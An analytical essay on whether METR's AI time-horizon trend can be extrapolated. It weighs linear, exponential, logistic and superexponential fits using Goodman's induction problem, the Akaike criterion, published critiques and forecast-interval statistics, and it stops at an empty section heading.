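In METR's January table, GPT-5 has a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes in November. The horizon rose by 106 minutes, or a factor of 1.5, in three months. If it rises by another 106 minutes every three months, it will reach about 12 hours in November 2026. If it rises by another factor of 1.5 every three months, it will reach about 27 hours. Both forecasts extend a straight line through the same two points, the first on a linear scale and the second on a logarithmic scale.

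The longer series does rule out a constant number of minutes per month, because the horizon rose far more slowly in 2023 than in 2025. But forecasters must also choose a horizontal axis, and the past data may not settle that choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that time horizons and training compute have both quadrupled every year. Plotted against the amount of compute, the logarithm of the horizon is a curve that flattens, because each further quadrupling takes four times as much additional compute as the last. Plotted against either the date or the logarithm of compute, it is a straight line, so those two charts fit the past equally well. If compute only doubles in each of the next three years, though, a forecaster who extends the line against dates will predict a 64-fold rise in the horizon, while one who extends it against the logarithm of compute will predict an eightfold rise.

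Even the choice of a time horizon as the thing to plot affects what counts as steady progress. By METR's logistic formula with $\beta = 1$, a system with a horizon of $h$ hours succeeds at four-hour tasks with probability $h/(h+4)$. Here is what happens as the horizon doubles at a constant pace:

| 50% time horizon | Success rate on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
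| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 80% |
| 32 hours | 89% |

From the same data, a researcher who tracks the success rate would report that progress was fastest when the horizon was around four hours and has slowed since, while one who tracks the horizon would report no slowdown. Both would be correct. "The trend will continue" is therefore too ambiguous to be a forecast, because it would mean different things to each of them.

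### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's solution relies on how people have used words in the past. He considers hypotheses that have some positive instances, no counterexamples and some undecided cases. When two of them conflict, he rejects the one whose terms people have used much less often to make predictions about new cases. People have often made such predictions with "green" and never with "grue", so Goodman calls "green" the better entrenched term.

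The term "50% time horizon" has little entrenchment of its own, because METR introduced it in 2025 and many of the forecasts made with it are about dates that haven't arrived. But Goodman allows a new term to inherit entrenchment from a broader one. A defender of the trend can therefore say that the time horizon is a measure of technological performance, and that engineers have projected constant doubling times for such measures since the 1960s, when Gordon Moore did so for components on a chip.

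Inherited entrenchment counts somewhat against "doubles until the end of 2027", which has no similar history of use. It doesn't help much against plateaus in general, because biologists and economists have long projected S-shaped growth, so levelling off is entrenched too. An old complaint about Goodman's rule is that a word's popularity among human beings seems a poor guide to what emeralds or computers will do. Goodman can answer that he was describing which inductions we accept as valid and never promised that they would succeed. That answer is not very useful to a forecaster who needs to know how capable AI systems will be in 2028.

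Other philosophers think projectibility depends on the world rather than on our vocabulary. They hold that we may project terms that pick out natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature regardless of our interests, such as the chemical elements. On this view, "green emerald" is projectible because emeralds share a composition that explains their colour.

Tasks that take a skilled person four hours probably don't form a natural kind, since two of them may demand quite different things of a machine. Still, the fit of METR's logistic curves shows that longer tasks are generally harder for AI systems, so human time must correlate with something that makes tasks harder for them, perhaps the number of steps that have to go right. Training compute has a better claim to being a natural kind, because an arithmetical operation is the same at every company and on every date. But someone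 could agree that compute is the right variable without knowing the shape of its curve, and so not know what ten times as much compute will do.

### Simplicity, and a statistical defence of it

Most people who reject "doubles until the end of 2027" would probably say that the steady trend is simpler. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several things this can mean, including fewer kinds of entity, fewer adjustable parameters and fewer extraneous assumptions. The steady trend makes one fewer assumption, but it doesn't have fewer adjustable parameters. Both hypotheses have two, a starting level and a doubling time, because the end of 2027 is fixed in the wording of the second hypothesis and isn't adjusted to fit the data.

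It is also unclear why the simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true. Bonk (2023) mentions in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting* that Quine and others thought simplicity was useful only as a practical aid to research, and that Putnam doubted the very notion.

Forster and Sober offered a better defence in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), whose title continues "Will Provide More Accurate Predictions". A curve with many adjustable parameters can pass very close to every point in a data set, but in doing so it follows the random errors along with the trend, and the next data will contain different errors. Statisticians call this overfitting. Philosophers had generally held that data can't indicate what form a curve should take, so that simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory must decide. Forster and Sober replied with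 a theorem that the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, which makes it possible to estimate from the data how well each form will predict. The result is the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores a family of curves, such as all straight lines, using the formula $\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$. Here $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the family, $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $L$ is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve, which is the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the probability density) that this curve assigns to the data. Researchers choose the family with the lowest score. Each additional parameter raises the score by 2, so it must increase $\ln L$ by more than 1 to be worth including. This penalty favors simpler families, which helps guard against overfitting.

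In an invented example, seven systems are released six months apart, and $t$ counts half-years from the middle one, running from −3 to 3. Measurement errors are normally distributed with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ of half a doubling, so $-2\ln L$ is the sum of the squared misses divided by $\sigma^2$, plus a constant that is the same for every curve and can be dropped. The best straight line for the horizon $H$ in minutes is $\log_2 H = 6 + t$, which is one doubling every half-year. The best cubic, which has four adjustable parameters, is $\log_2 H = 6 + t - (t^3 - 7t)/24$.

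| Curve | $k$ | Squared misses ÷ $\sigma^2$ | AIC | Horizon at the last system | Forecast one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 hours | 34 hours |
| Cubic | 4 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 7.2 hours | 2.5 hours |

The cubic fits the data more closely than the line, but its two additional parameters add a penalty of 4 points and the closer fit offsets only 1.5 of them, so the line has the better score. The two curves differ by at most a fifth at the seven release dates, but a year later their forecasts differ by a factor of fourteen.

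The same procedure cannot settle the question about 2027. The steady trend and the trend that stops have the same two parameters and pass through the same values at every date with data, so $L$ is the same and their AIC scores are tied. Counting the stopping date as a third parameter would add 2 points to the score of the trend that stops, but the conditions of Akaike's theorem would no longer hold, because past observations cannot help to estimate a date that lies after all of them.

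A parameter count can also mislead if the family was built from the fit. Anyone could write the cubic's four fitted numbers into its definition, say it has no adjustable parameters and claim an AIC of 3.5, which easily beats the line. AIC is meant to compare families that somebody had a reason to consider before looking at the fit, and Myrvold and Harper (2002) stress in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* that it doesn't supply that reason. They add that Akaike's theorem concerns averages. For a single data set, chance variation in the scores can easily exceed the differences between families, so a margin of 2.5 points from seven systems is weak evidence.

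### Accuracy on more data of the same kind

Forster (2002), in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, later pointed out that the theorem concerns only the data that would result from repeating the same experiment. A curve that predicts those data well may do badly when new data cover a wider range. Forster calls the first kind of success interpolative accuracy and the second extrapolative accuracy. AIC is meant to achieve only the first. He also treats errors of extrapolation as different in kind from errors in estimating parameters. He thinks simplicity may help control both, and that the standard criteria are therefore incomplete versions of Occam's razor.

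For METR's series, repeating the experiment would mean measuring more systems with the same release dates as those already measured, but a forecast for 2028 is about a year in which no system in the data was released.

Myrvold and Harper give an example of a model that scores well but extrapolates very badly. They generate 100 points between −1 and 1 that scatter around a bell-shaped curve, $10e^{-x^2}$, and fit sums of sine and cosine waves to them. Five terms do well and more than five overfit, so the criterion works as it should. But each wave repeats every two units, so at $x = 2$ the fitted curve returns to its value at $x = 0$, which is close to 10, while the true curve has dropped to about 0.2.

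New data can be of a different kind even when they lie between the old ones. Myrvold and Harper fit a polynomial with five parameters to the distances and periods of the six planets that Kepler knew. If all future data are further measurements of those six planets, the polynomial will predict them better than Kepler's law does, since it passes closer to the actual values. It would be much less reliable for a body orbiting between Mars and Jupiter. Myrvold and Harper therefore find Forster's word "interpolative" a little misleading.

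One can partly repair the criterion. The trouble, as van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, describes it, is that AIC estimates how well a curve will predict new outputs at the old inputs. He replaces the penalty $2k$ with $k + \kappa$, where $\kappa$ depends on the input for which someone wants a prediction. For a straight line with known error variance,

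$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{(t' - \bar t)^2}{s^2}$$

where $t'$ is the date of the forecast, $\bar t$ is the average date in the data and $s^2$ is the average squared distance of the data from $\bar t$. The penalty grows with distance because a small error in the slope does more damage further out. In the invented example, for a forecast one year past the last system, the line's penalty rises from 4 to 9.25 and the cubic's from 8 to 310.5. The original AIC greatly understated how dangerous it was to extrapolate the cubic.

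Van Ommen's derivation still assumes that the family contains the true curve, at the new input as well as the old ones. Suppose the two hypotheses about doubling are that growth in the invented series continues or that it stops one year after the last system, and someone wants a forecast for three years after that system. The penalty is 23.25 for steady growth and 9.25 for growth that stops, because an error in the slope adds no further forecast error once the curve is flat. Both curves fit the data equally well, so the corrected criterion selects the plateau by 14 points, even though no observation favours it. The correction measures how precisely the data determine each curve if that curve is right, so a forecaster can't use it to judge whether the curve is right.

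Akaike's condition requires the same probability distribution to generate both the data used for fitting and the data to be predicted. In *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, Moll, Steel and Montgomery use a case from ecology to argue that forecasts of complicated systems are unlikely to meet this condition. They add that scientists and philosophers had noticed the limitation before but often forget it.

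A more direct approach is to test curves on the kind of prediction they will be used to make. Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, estimate a model's parameters under one experimental design and then check its predictions under a new one. Ordinary cross-validation would check them on new data from the same design. The nearest equivalent for a trend is to fit a curve to earlier systems and use it to predict later ones. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 146 minutes for November. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a lower bound of 170.

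So the test can reject a curve, and here it counts against the seven-month doubling time. It counts equally against "every seven months until the end of 2027, then flat", and it would have supported both equally if the prediction had been right, because the two differ only after 2027 and the existing data ends before then. More generally, *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, a paper in econometrics, warns that if the process changes in a way that none of the candidate models includes, both information criteria and tests on held-back data may select a model that forecasts worse than the best one available.

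Physicists have met Goodman's problem and still extrapolate with confidence. The philosopher Howard Stein once asked Harper how Newton could exclude a law of gravity that follows the inverse square at the distances of the six planets but differs wildly in between. More observations of the same orbits would not exclude it, and neither can AIC. Myrvold and Harper answer that Newton had more than a well-fitting curve. In his theory, each planet's orbit measures the strength of the same field around the sun, so one can use any of them to calculate the acceleration at a distance where there is no planet. At seven times the earth's distance, the six results run from 0.8055 to 0.8120 (in earth distances per year squared), a spread of less than one per cent. They argue that the extrapolation is justified by the conviction that these are measurements of a single cause, whereas the coefficients of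 the polynomial for the planets only describe a curve.

A comparable test for METR's series is to use different past periods to predict the same unobserved point. METR's three doubling times give predictions ranging from 19 to 93 hours for the horizon a year after Claude Opus 4.5, even though the three periods share many systems, which should bring the predictions closer together. Given that spread, METR's doubling time looks more like one of the polynomial's coefficients than like the exponent in Newton's law.

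## Can the data tell steady exponential growth from growth that levels off or speeds up?

If a trend kept doubling until the end of 2027 and then stopped abruptly, the earlier data would give no warning. But growth often slows gradually before it ends, so a forecaster might be able to see a plateau coming. The usual model of this slowdown is the logistic curve, and a little algebra shows how much warning it would give.

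### How late a plateau becomes visible

Let $L$ be the ceiling, $t_0$ the date of the inflection point and $k$ the initial growth rate. The logistic curve is

$$f(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before $t_0$ the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, and the curve nearly coincides with the exponential $g(t) = L e^{k(t-t_0)}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{f}{g} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(t-t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{f}{L}.$$

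A logistic curve lies below the exponential it started from by the fraction $f/L$, the share of its ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the logistic. The logistic's growth rate falls by the same fraction, so a doubling time that began as $D$ has lengthened to $D/(1 - f/L)$.

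Here is how this looks if the early doubling time is 131 days, METR's estimate for systems released since 2023:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential ÷ logistic | Doubling time at that moment | Distance from the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 132 days | 29 months before |
| 10% | 1.11 | 146 days | 14 months before |
| 25% | 1.33 | 175 days | 7 months before |
| 50% | 2 | 262 days | |
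| 75% | 4 | 524 days | 7 months after |
| 90% | 10 | 1,310 days | 14 months after |

In a note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that the usual error in a measured horizon is a factor of about two in either direction, and more for recent systems. The curves don't differ by a factor of two until the inflection point, and fourteen months later they differ by a factor of ten.

The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because the systems share much of their error and shared errors hardly affect the slope. Several systems in a row could therefore reveal a gap smaller than one system's error. But a forecaster has to estimate the initial exponential from the same points, so some of the slowing will look like a slightly longer doubling time. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time has risen from 131 to 146 days, which is still within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161.

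METR's chart can also fail to show large changes that did happen. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. The newer system was obviously more capable, according to the post, yet the two confidence intervals overlap substantially. To act early on a bend in the trend, people would need to see it over a short stretch, but the trend is visible only over several years.

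METR's researchers reached much the same conclusion in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They rejected linear and hyperbolic curves because both fitted poorly, but they couldn't reject a logistic curve for that reason, since its early part looks very similar to an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, they wrote, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They kept the exponential because it fitted 12 frontier systems very well with only two parameters, and they expected curves with more parameters to overfit. Such simplicity is a much better reason to summarize the data with an exponential than to forecast with one.

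### A logistic curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's published horizons for 15 state-of-the-art systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, all measured on METR's older suite of 170 tasks. They chose the ceiling, pace and inflection date that minimised the average squared difference between the curve and the measurements.

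The fitted logistic curve had its inflection point at 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These values make sense only in squared minutes, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential.

That result depends on measuring errors in minutes. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting one minute for a two-minute system counts as much as predicting one hour for a two-hour system. If errors are instead squared in minutes, the comparison depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon adds about 80 to the mean squared error across 15 systems, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4, which METR measured at 5.4 minutes, adds about 2.

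The logistic comes close to making that prediction about GPT-4. We can estimate its ceiling from the inflection date, when a logistic is at half its ceiling. On METR's older suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the inflection date was therefore about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. A curve with this ceiling and inflection date that also passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds, which is too short by a factor of about fifty.

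The doubling time of a logistic curve can only lengthen, but METR's doubling time is shorter for recent systems than for the whole series. Any single logistic must therefore miss either the early systems or the late ones by a large factor. When error is measured in minutes, missing the early systems adds little to the total because their time horizons are short.

The logistic would also have fitted at least as well if growth had been perfectly exponential. An exponential is the limiting case of a logistic with a very high ceiling, so the best logistic can never do worse than the best exponential on the data used for fitting, if both are judged by the same measure of error. Here the measures differed, because METR had chosen its exponential to minimise errors in logarithms. Akaike's penalty would not have fixed the comparison. It adds 2 points for the third parameter but doesn't correct the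 error model, which here assumes that a five-minute error is equally likely for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ge and colleagues concede that they had too few systems to hold any back for testing, and that comparing the curves' errors is unfair because the curves had different targets.

### Progress as a relay of technologies

Their second model is more interesting because it contains a reason for a plateau. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities:

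$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. For systems without that training, $r$ is zero. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. The equation is based on the idea that a new technology improves fastest soon after its introduction. Developers began training systems to reason in 2024, so one would expect rapid gains since then and an eventual slowdown.

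Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, each factor grows exponentially, and the product's growth rate is the sum of theirs. As each factor levels off, its contribution to that rate disappears. The product flattens only after the last inflection point, so growth can look roughly exponential for a long time even though every factor eventually levels off. On this view, someone who extends METR's line is predicting that new breakthroughs will keep replacing the exhausted ones. Ge and colleagues grant that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but they leave it to people who know the field to say whether another on the scale of reasoning is likely.

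The theorem supports their hypothesis less directly than it may seem. The doubling time can only lengthen in a pure product of logistics, as in a single logistic. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because the model adds the reasoning term to 1 and switches it on partway through the series, and the theorem doesn't cover these features.

They fitted the two-part model to the passes and fails on individual tasks, using three different shapes for the two abilities. The mean squared error was 204 with logistic curves, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials. They take this as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible within their model. But if $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's exponential, which had an error of 340. The exponential version can therefore reproduce METR's curve, yet its error was eight times as large, because the procedure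 maximised the probability of the passes and fails instead of minimising the squared error in minutes. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about the shape of progress.

The fit put the inflection of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning ability at 6 June 2026. The second date was still four months away when the paper appeared, and the researchers estimated it from a little over a year of reasoning systems. As the algebra above shows, it is very hard to locate a future inflection from the early part of a curve.

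Ge and colleagues say in their abstract that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They call continued exponential growth plausible and accept that the data alone can't rule out either alternative. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps the disclaimer but has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their analysis supports the cautious claim but not the title.

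### What the next systems showed

METR had already measured a system above the three-hour ceiling. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, at 289 minutes on the older suite. That estimate was weak evidence on its own, because its interval began at 110 minutes, below the ceiling.

The next measurement was much harder to reconcile with the curve. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours. Part of the difference comes from the new task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the curve's ceiling by 55% too would bring it only to about five hours, roughly the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

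The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the preprint came out, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among plateaus that people announced too early. It argues that a trend that must eventually flatten need not do so when someone analyses it.

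Both verdicts are fair for the single logistic with a ceiling near three hours, but they don't settle whether the two-part model is right. In its creators' own comparison, that model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026. A result from a February system could therefore hardly distinguish the two, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored above both. METR's November 2026 update reportedly found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which would be unexpected in a plateau. But a logistic gains most in absolute terms at its inflection point, and the model had placed that point only five months earlier.

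The 12 hours are also a soft number. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) works through several choices that would have been just as reasonable:

- Other curves for the relation between task length and success lower recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.
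- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of frontier systems by around 30%, though METR can't exclude anything from no reduction to 60%.

Any of these values would be far above 200 minutes, so the logistic, with its three-hour plateau, fails regardless. Steady growth from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would reach about 7 hours after ten weeks at METR's slowest doubling time and about 9 hours at its fastest. The plausible values for Claude Opus 4.6 include both, so the measurement can't show whether growth was steady or speeding up.

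### Four curves that fit about equally well

Moss compared the curves most systematically, in the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss replaced METR's separate fits for the horizons and the trend with one Bayesian model, which starts from a probability distribution over all the unknown quantities and updates it on the pass/fail results. The model gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it can vary between tasks of the same length, which METR's model doesn't allow for.

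Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so if ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. Moss compared linear growth in ability with a quadratic, a power law and an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, using a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from the others. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and all four models' predicted success rates matched the actual ones about equally well.

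The forecasts did not match. These are the mean dates at which each curve reaches a one-month and a 125-year horizon, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the date with 95% probability if the model is right):

| Path of ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
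| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| With a ceiling | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Some forecasters have used a 125-year horizon as the threshold for an AI system that can automate coding. The straight line and the quadratic reach it two and a half years apart, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches even one month. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within one curve, and Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow even for that, because he had to treat the human times as exactly known.

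He also tried a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. The Bayesian analysis required an initial distribution for that date, and fitting the model to all of METR's results barely changed it. The final distribution therefore mostly reflected the initial assumption and couldn't be treated as a finding.

A METR staff member replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend well. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The objection is sensible because a curve that bends strongly over two years may fit poorly over six.

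Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data from both of METR's suites. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points, so the longer record did not narrow the choice. The combined data also has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth curve fits well. Moss thinks it is acceptable, and probably preferable, to leave the older systems out of a forecast. He didn't test a line with a break, though he had thought one looked like a better match for METR's charts.

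Like ordinary cross-validation, Moss's scores favor curves that accurately predict data from the same period, and the four curves mostly agree over that period.

### What it means that no bend is visible

METR, Moss and METR's critics at Pennsylvania disagree about a good deal, but they all accept that you can't tell from the measurements alone which curve is right. As Moss puts it, "Your priors rule here." Priors are whatever a forecaster knows apart from the series itself, such as facts about chip supply, training methods or the history of similar technologies.

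The lack of a visible slowdown, often cited by people who expect exponential growth to continue, is good evidence only against a ceiling close to the current level. Suppose that growth is logistic and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon really is 12 hours. If the ceiling were 15 hours, the logistic curve would by now be at one-fifth of its initial exponential, and METR would very probably have noticed. If the ceiling were 120 hours, or three working weeks, the curve would be only 10% below the exponential, and METR's chart would look as it does now. With an early doubling time of 131 days, that curve would reach its inflection point in about 14 months, in the spring of 2027.

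Data favor one hypothesis over another only to the extent that they are more probable under it. Steady exponential growth and growth with a ceiling of 120 hours look nearly the same up to 12 hours, so a forecaster who thought them equally likely before seeing data in that range should still think them about equally likely. The absence of a bend so far is evidence only against bends that would already be visible.

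None of this makes a plateau likely. Every exponential must end somewhere, but the ceiling could be 120 hours or 120 years. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* therefore argues that anyone who predicts AI will stop short of some level should either provide a causal model or explain why they depart from the default expectation for a trend that nobody can explain. Ge and colleagues did provide a causal model with their account of reasoning, but their plain logistic was supported only by its fit to the data.

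### Growth that speeds up

Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, needs the same kind of support and is also hard to detect at first. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. After 524 days, a steady trend has doubled four times and the accelerating one 4.35 times, so their horizons differ by a factor of 1.3. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time, the factor is 1.8. All three trends would lie within METR's usual error for a single system.

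Yet if the first doubling takes $D$ and each later one a fraction $r$ of the time before it, infinitely many doublings take only

$$D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-r}.$$

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 5% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 7.2 years. If each takes 10% less, this happens after 3.6 years, and if doubling times don't shrink, it never happens. METR describes this sensitivity in the timelines model of AI Futures, a forecasting group. One parameter in that model controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. Adjusting it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on it.

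A future system that could do everything human experts can do, at least half the time, would have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate wouldn't fall below 50% at any task length. METR's researchers infer in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that if anyone builds such a system, the trend in horizons must become faster than exponential by that date. The inference is sound, but it depends on the system being built and doesn't show when the change would start. Forecasters can't use it to choose a curve for predicting when such a system will arrive without already assuming that it will.

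METR's series itself also shows a shorter doubling time for recent systems, and the 2025 paper found that o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.006$).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) goes further by testing curves on later data. Epoch fitted eight curves to the earliest systems in a series, predicted how systems released over the following months would perform, then added one system and repeated this. The main test predicted six months ahead. Epoch ran it on METR's horizons, its own Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. In the first three, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. It found none in WeirdML, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

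This is better evidence of acceleration than a close fit would be, but it isn't clear evidence of superexponential growth. The curve that predicted best across the three accelerating series consists of two straight lines with a jump between them, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models is two to three times steeper. Epoch AI took logarithms of METR's series, so there the two lines mean one constant doubling time followed by a shorter one. Extending the second line gives fast exponential growth with no further acceleration. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual series, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't pin down a precise growth rate.

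Epoch's test also provides very little evidence about whether progress will level off, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Three must speed up, two can speed up or stay straight, one is a straight line, and two can change slope. The test does provide evidence about whether progress has accelerated.

Some of the acceleration in METR's series could come from the measurements. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are too long, they inflate the time horizons of the strongest systems and make growth look like it is speeding up when it isn't. METR reports that one of its researchers raised this worry about the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR also notes that the lengths of the longest tasks in a noisy set are likely to be overestimated, since extreme values are often partly due to error.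 Most of the alternative methods it tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems.

To predict future growth, a forecaster again has to consider its causes. METR's researchers think that reinforcement learning, which may explain the faster growth since 2024, will probably keep growth above the earlier trend, but say its gains may have been a one-time boost. The same explanation of the data can therefore support a forecast of faster or slower growth, depending on how much more improvement reinforcement learning can bring.

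Their other reason for expecting acceleration is that AI systems may take over part of AI research. They thought substantial automation was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and that it would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon. If horizons pass that level and the doubling time stays the same, this reason no longer supports a superexponential forecast. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated, and none of the suite's tasks was longer than 30 hours. So for most of 2026, METR's chart could not have shown whether the predicted acceleration was happening.

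## How much can a few recent observations support?

Even if a forecaster has settled on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a handful of recent systems leaves its slope uncertain, and an error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead it goes. A standard statistical formula gives the range the forecaster should report. That range is a best case, because the formula is correct only if the line has the right shape and each system is an independent observation.

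### The forecast interval

Let $\hat y_0$ be the height of a fitted line at the forecast date $x_0$. The forecast interval for a new observation at that date is

$$\hat y_0 \;\pm\; t^{*} \cdot s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\bar x$ is their average date.

- $s$ measures how far the observations typically lie from the line. To get it, one adds up the squared misses, divides by $n-2$ and takes the square root. The divisor is $n-2$ because a line can pass exactly through any two points, so only the others carry information about scatter.
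- The 1 under the root allows for the new system's own scatter. Even a perfectly known line would not predict a single system exactly.
- $1/n$ allows for error in the height of the line at the average date.
- The last term allows for error in the slope. $S_{xx}$ is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their average, so it is small when the observations lie close together in time. The numerator grows with the square of the distance to the forecast date.
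- $t^{*}$ turns the result into a 95% interval. It would be 1.96 if $s$ were known exactly. Since $s$ is itself an estimate, the multiplier is larger: 3.18 for five observations and 12.7 for three.

Here are the five systems from 2025 for which METR gave new estimates in January 2026. The last column shows the line that best fits the logarithms of their horizons.

| System | Release date | 50% time horizon | Fitted line |
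|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | 70 minutes |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 minutes | 117 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 184 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 350 minutes |

The fit looks excellent. It accounts for 92% of the variance in the logarithms ($R^2 = 0.92$), and $s$ is 0.308 doublings, so a typical miss is a factor of about 1.24. The estimated doubling time is 118 days, but its 95% interval is 76 to 257 days. That interval includes all three of METR's published doubling times, which range from 89 days since 2024 to 196 days since 2019.

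For a forecast one year after Claude Opus 4.5, $x_0$ is 523 days from the average date and $S_{xx}$ is 45,470 squared days. The half-width of the interval is

$$3.18 \times 0.308 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.2 + 6.0} \approx 2.63 \text{ doublings},$$

or a factor of 6.2 in either direction. The best estimate is 50 hours and the interval runs from 8 to 309 hours. More than four fifths of the total under the root comes from the slope term. The scatter that a reader sees on the chart contributes only the 1, so a chart can look very tidy and still support only a very loose forecast.

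The same line gives much more useful answers for nearer dates:

| Time after Claude Opus 4.5 | Best estimate | 95% forecast interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 9 hours | 3–25 hours |
| One year | 50 hours | 8–309 hours |
| Two years | 426 hours | 23–7,900 hours |

After two years the interval extends from about half a working week to almost four working years, so quoting only the 426 hours leaves out how uncertain an extrapolation from five systems is.

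Later measurements agree with the line so far. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, at 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That result comes from METR's November 2026 update, almost exactly a year after the last of the five systems. But an interval from 8 to 309 hours is so wide that most plausible results would fall inside it. METR's three doubling times give forecasts of 19, 37 and 93 hours, all within the interval, so a result near 40 hours does little to show which of them was right.

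### Why even this interval is too narrow

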